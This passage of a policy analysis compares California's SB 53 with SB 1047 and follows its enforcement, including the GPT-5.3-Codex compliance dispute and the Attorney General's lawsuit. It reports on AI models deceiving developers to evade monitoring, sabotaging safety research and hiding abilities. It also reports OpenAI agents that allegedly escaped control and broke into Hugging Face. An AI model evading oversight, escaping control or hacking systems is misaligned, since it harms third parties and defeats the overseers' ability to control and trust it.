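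- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- the security of unreleased model weights
- risks from its own internal use of models, such as a model getting around oversight

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Seoul commitments did not explicitly cover internal use.

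The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This largely addressed Amodei's August 2024 complaint about misleading safety statements.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is about 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face this penalty if it fails to report them.

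| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | The company's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Required | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
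| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 keeps the idea of a duty of care only in its opening findings, which state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". No section requires developers to take such care.

#### What legislators removed in 2025

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own protocols. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to have that ability. At the time, the bill required a protocol to describe its contents "in specific detail", and required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to explain why.

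None of these provisions is in the final text. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside red-teamer who discovers a problem. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

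The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The July version of SB 53 covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers theft or loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and had not yet used it to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

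A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this requirement a world first. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

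### Did SB 53 codify the pledges?

Wiener's office wrote that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made to test their models and establish safety protocols, the same claim Wiener had made for SB 1047. Unlike in 2024, the statute itself partly supports the claim. In the statute's findings, the Legislature says that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough.

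SB 53 requires large developers to do nearly everything that signatories of the Seoul commitments promised about publishing and updating a safety framework, and also to comply with that framework. Like the Seoul text, it lets each company set its own thresholds. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the law created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. Liability for such harms had been the most contested part of SB 1047.

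But SB 53 does not include the strongest Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. The law enforces that promise only if the company has written it into its framework, and the company can remove it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and published its reasons, which SB 53 seems to allow.

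SB 53 matches the White House pledges less closely. It requires a large developer to describe and follow its approach to assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not list tests the developer must run, whereas the 2023 pledge listed areas to examine. Both call for public reports, though SB 53 does not require them to cover bias or other societal risks. SB 53 also requires incident reports to the state and an anonymous reporting channel for employees, which neither set of pledges included.

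The word "codifies" describes SB 53 more accurately than SB 1047, mostly because SB 53 requires less, but it applies to only a few companies. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, and if Brookings' estimate is right, fewer than half of them are subject to SB 53's main duties.

### Who supported each bill

Anthropic never quite endorsed SB 1047, but it supported SB 53. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and its main rivals already followed. It also warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

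OpenAI did not appear on the committee's list of opponents. In an August 2025 letter, it asked California to treat a developer as compliant if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The final law adopted little of this request, allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting. Brookings wrote that OpenAI and Google had not opposed the law, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against it.

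Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They objected that the state could fine a company $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

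These groups also argued that the revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could quote the governor's own working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was similar, and it applies at least as well to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. Since Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, he may have cared less about which companies SB 1047 covered than about what it required of them.

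SB 53 had about as much support in the Legislature as SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, compared with 29 to 9 for SB 1047. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, which is quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Does the law reward modest promises?

A law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and fines them for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a strict safeguard risks a fine whenever it falls short, while a company that commits to nothing specific avoids that risk. Most companies may soon publish frameworks that promise little.

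SB 53 similarly gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The Attorney General can enforce a promise to run specific tests by specific dates, but can do very little with a list of measures a company "may" use. Company lawyers are likely to notice this. SB 1047 would have been less vulnerable to this problem because it included a standard of reasonable care.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, and a large developer that left out thresholds altogether would be breaking the law. But a company could cover all ten subjects and commit itself to almost nothing under each. As the committee's staff noted, the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

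How much the list achieves may depend on how California applies it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices the state still has to make. Some of the guide's contributors now work for the parties involved. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the Office of Emergency Services.

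Publication also lets anyone compare companies' frameworks and ask why one developer tests modified copies of its models and another does not. SB 53 also requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This puts some pressure on developers with weaker rules, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not let a court count rivals' better rules against a developer.

Public scrutiny is probably the strongest reply to the objection that these laws encourage companies to promise less. Companies want customers, employees and legislators to trust them, and an obviously evasive framework could hurt them more than a $1 million fine. But scrutiny works only if someone outside the company reads the framework closely enough to notice a gap, and Brookings raised the related worry that transparency reports could gradually become boilerplate. The small fine has mixed effects,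 since a company that can easily afford it has little financial reason to weaken its framework, but also little financial reason to keep an expensive promise.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, barely a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explained that such a failure, which used to be only a broken promise, could now violate the law.

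OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

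The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

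OpenAI may have complied if the framework was truly ambiguous. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. The court might also have to decide when a clarification counts as a modification. If a company can narrow a rule by explaining it in a release document, it gets much of the benefit of rewriting the rule without having to justify a change.

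The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about modest promises. Outsiders noticed the discrepancy within days, as supporters of transparency would have hoped. But they could notice it only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule, and a vaguer framework would have given them no grounds for complaint. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

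The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint did show that OpenAI regarded itself as covered, because the company defended its compliance when it could have argued that its models fell below the law's computing threshold. Brookings had written that no existing model reached that threshold.

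### The Attorney General sues OpenAI

California's first big case against a frontier developer over loss of control came from the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. His office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

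On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws instead of SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

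The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. Loss of control of a model must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack. An incident in which a model deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring could have been reportable without any injury, but only if it also materially increased catastrophic risk.

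The older laws also offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 does not mention. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties he is seeking are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

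OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on whether the state's allegations are true.

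The deception claim resembles a theory Kelley Drye described in 2023, that a state could use ordinary consumer law against a company that broke a public safety promise. If Bonta wins on that claim, companies will have reason to be careful about any safety assurance they give, including those outside their frameworks. That would strengthen voluntary promises but also give lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

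### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and, like SB 53, had its penalties cut sharply before it became law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

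Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had twice dropped an audit requirement. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test, which outsiders could not learn from a published summary. But auditing a company against its own framework does not make the framework stricter, so a company with few commitments will have an easy audit.

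### Companies ask for stricter rules

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that California's law should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune thought the company might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. Supporting stricter rules could also help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after the attack.

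Dario Amodei went much further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

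This is a return to an outside standard, and a tougher one than SB 1047's. In July 2024, Anthropic mostly opposed letting officials judge safety plans in advance, but its chief executive now wanted them to be able to stop a training run.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than competitors that have none. The charge is harder to apply to the power to block training and the compulsory wait, because both would restrict Anthropic, one of the companies closest to building much stronger models. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown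 in September, but a company can support a general slowdown and still oppose a law that lets the government decide when it must stop.
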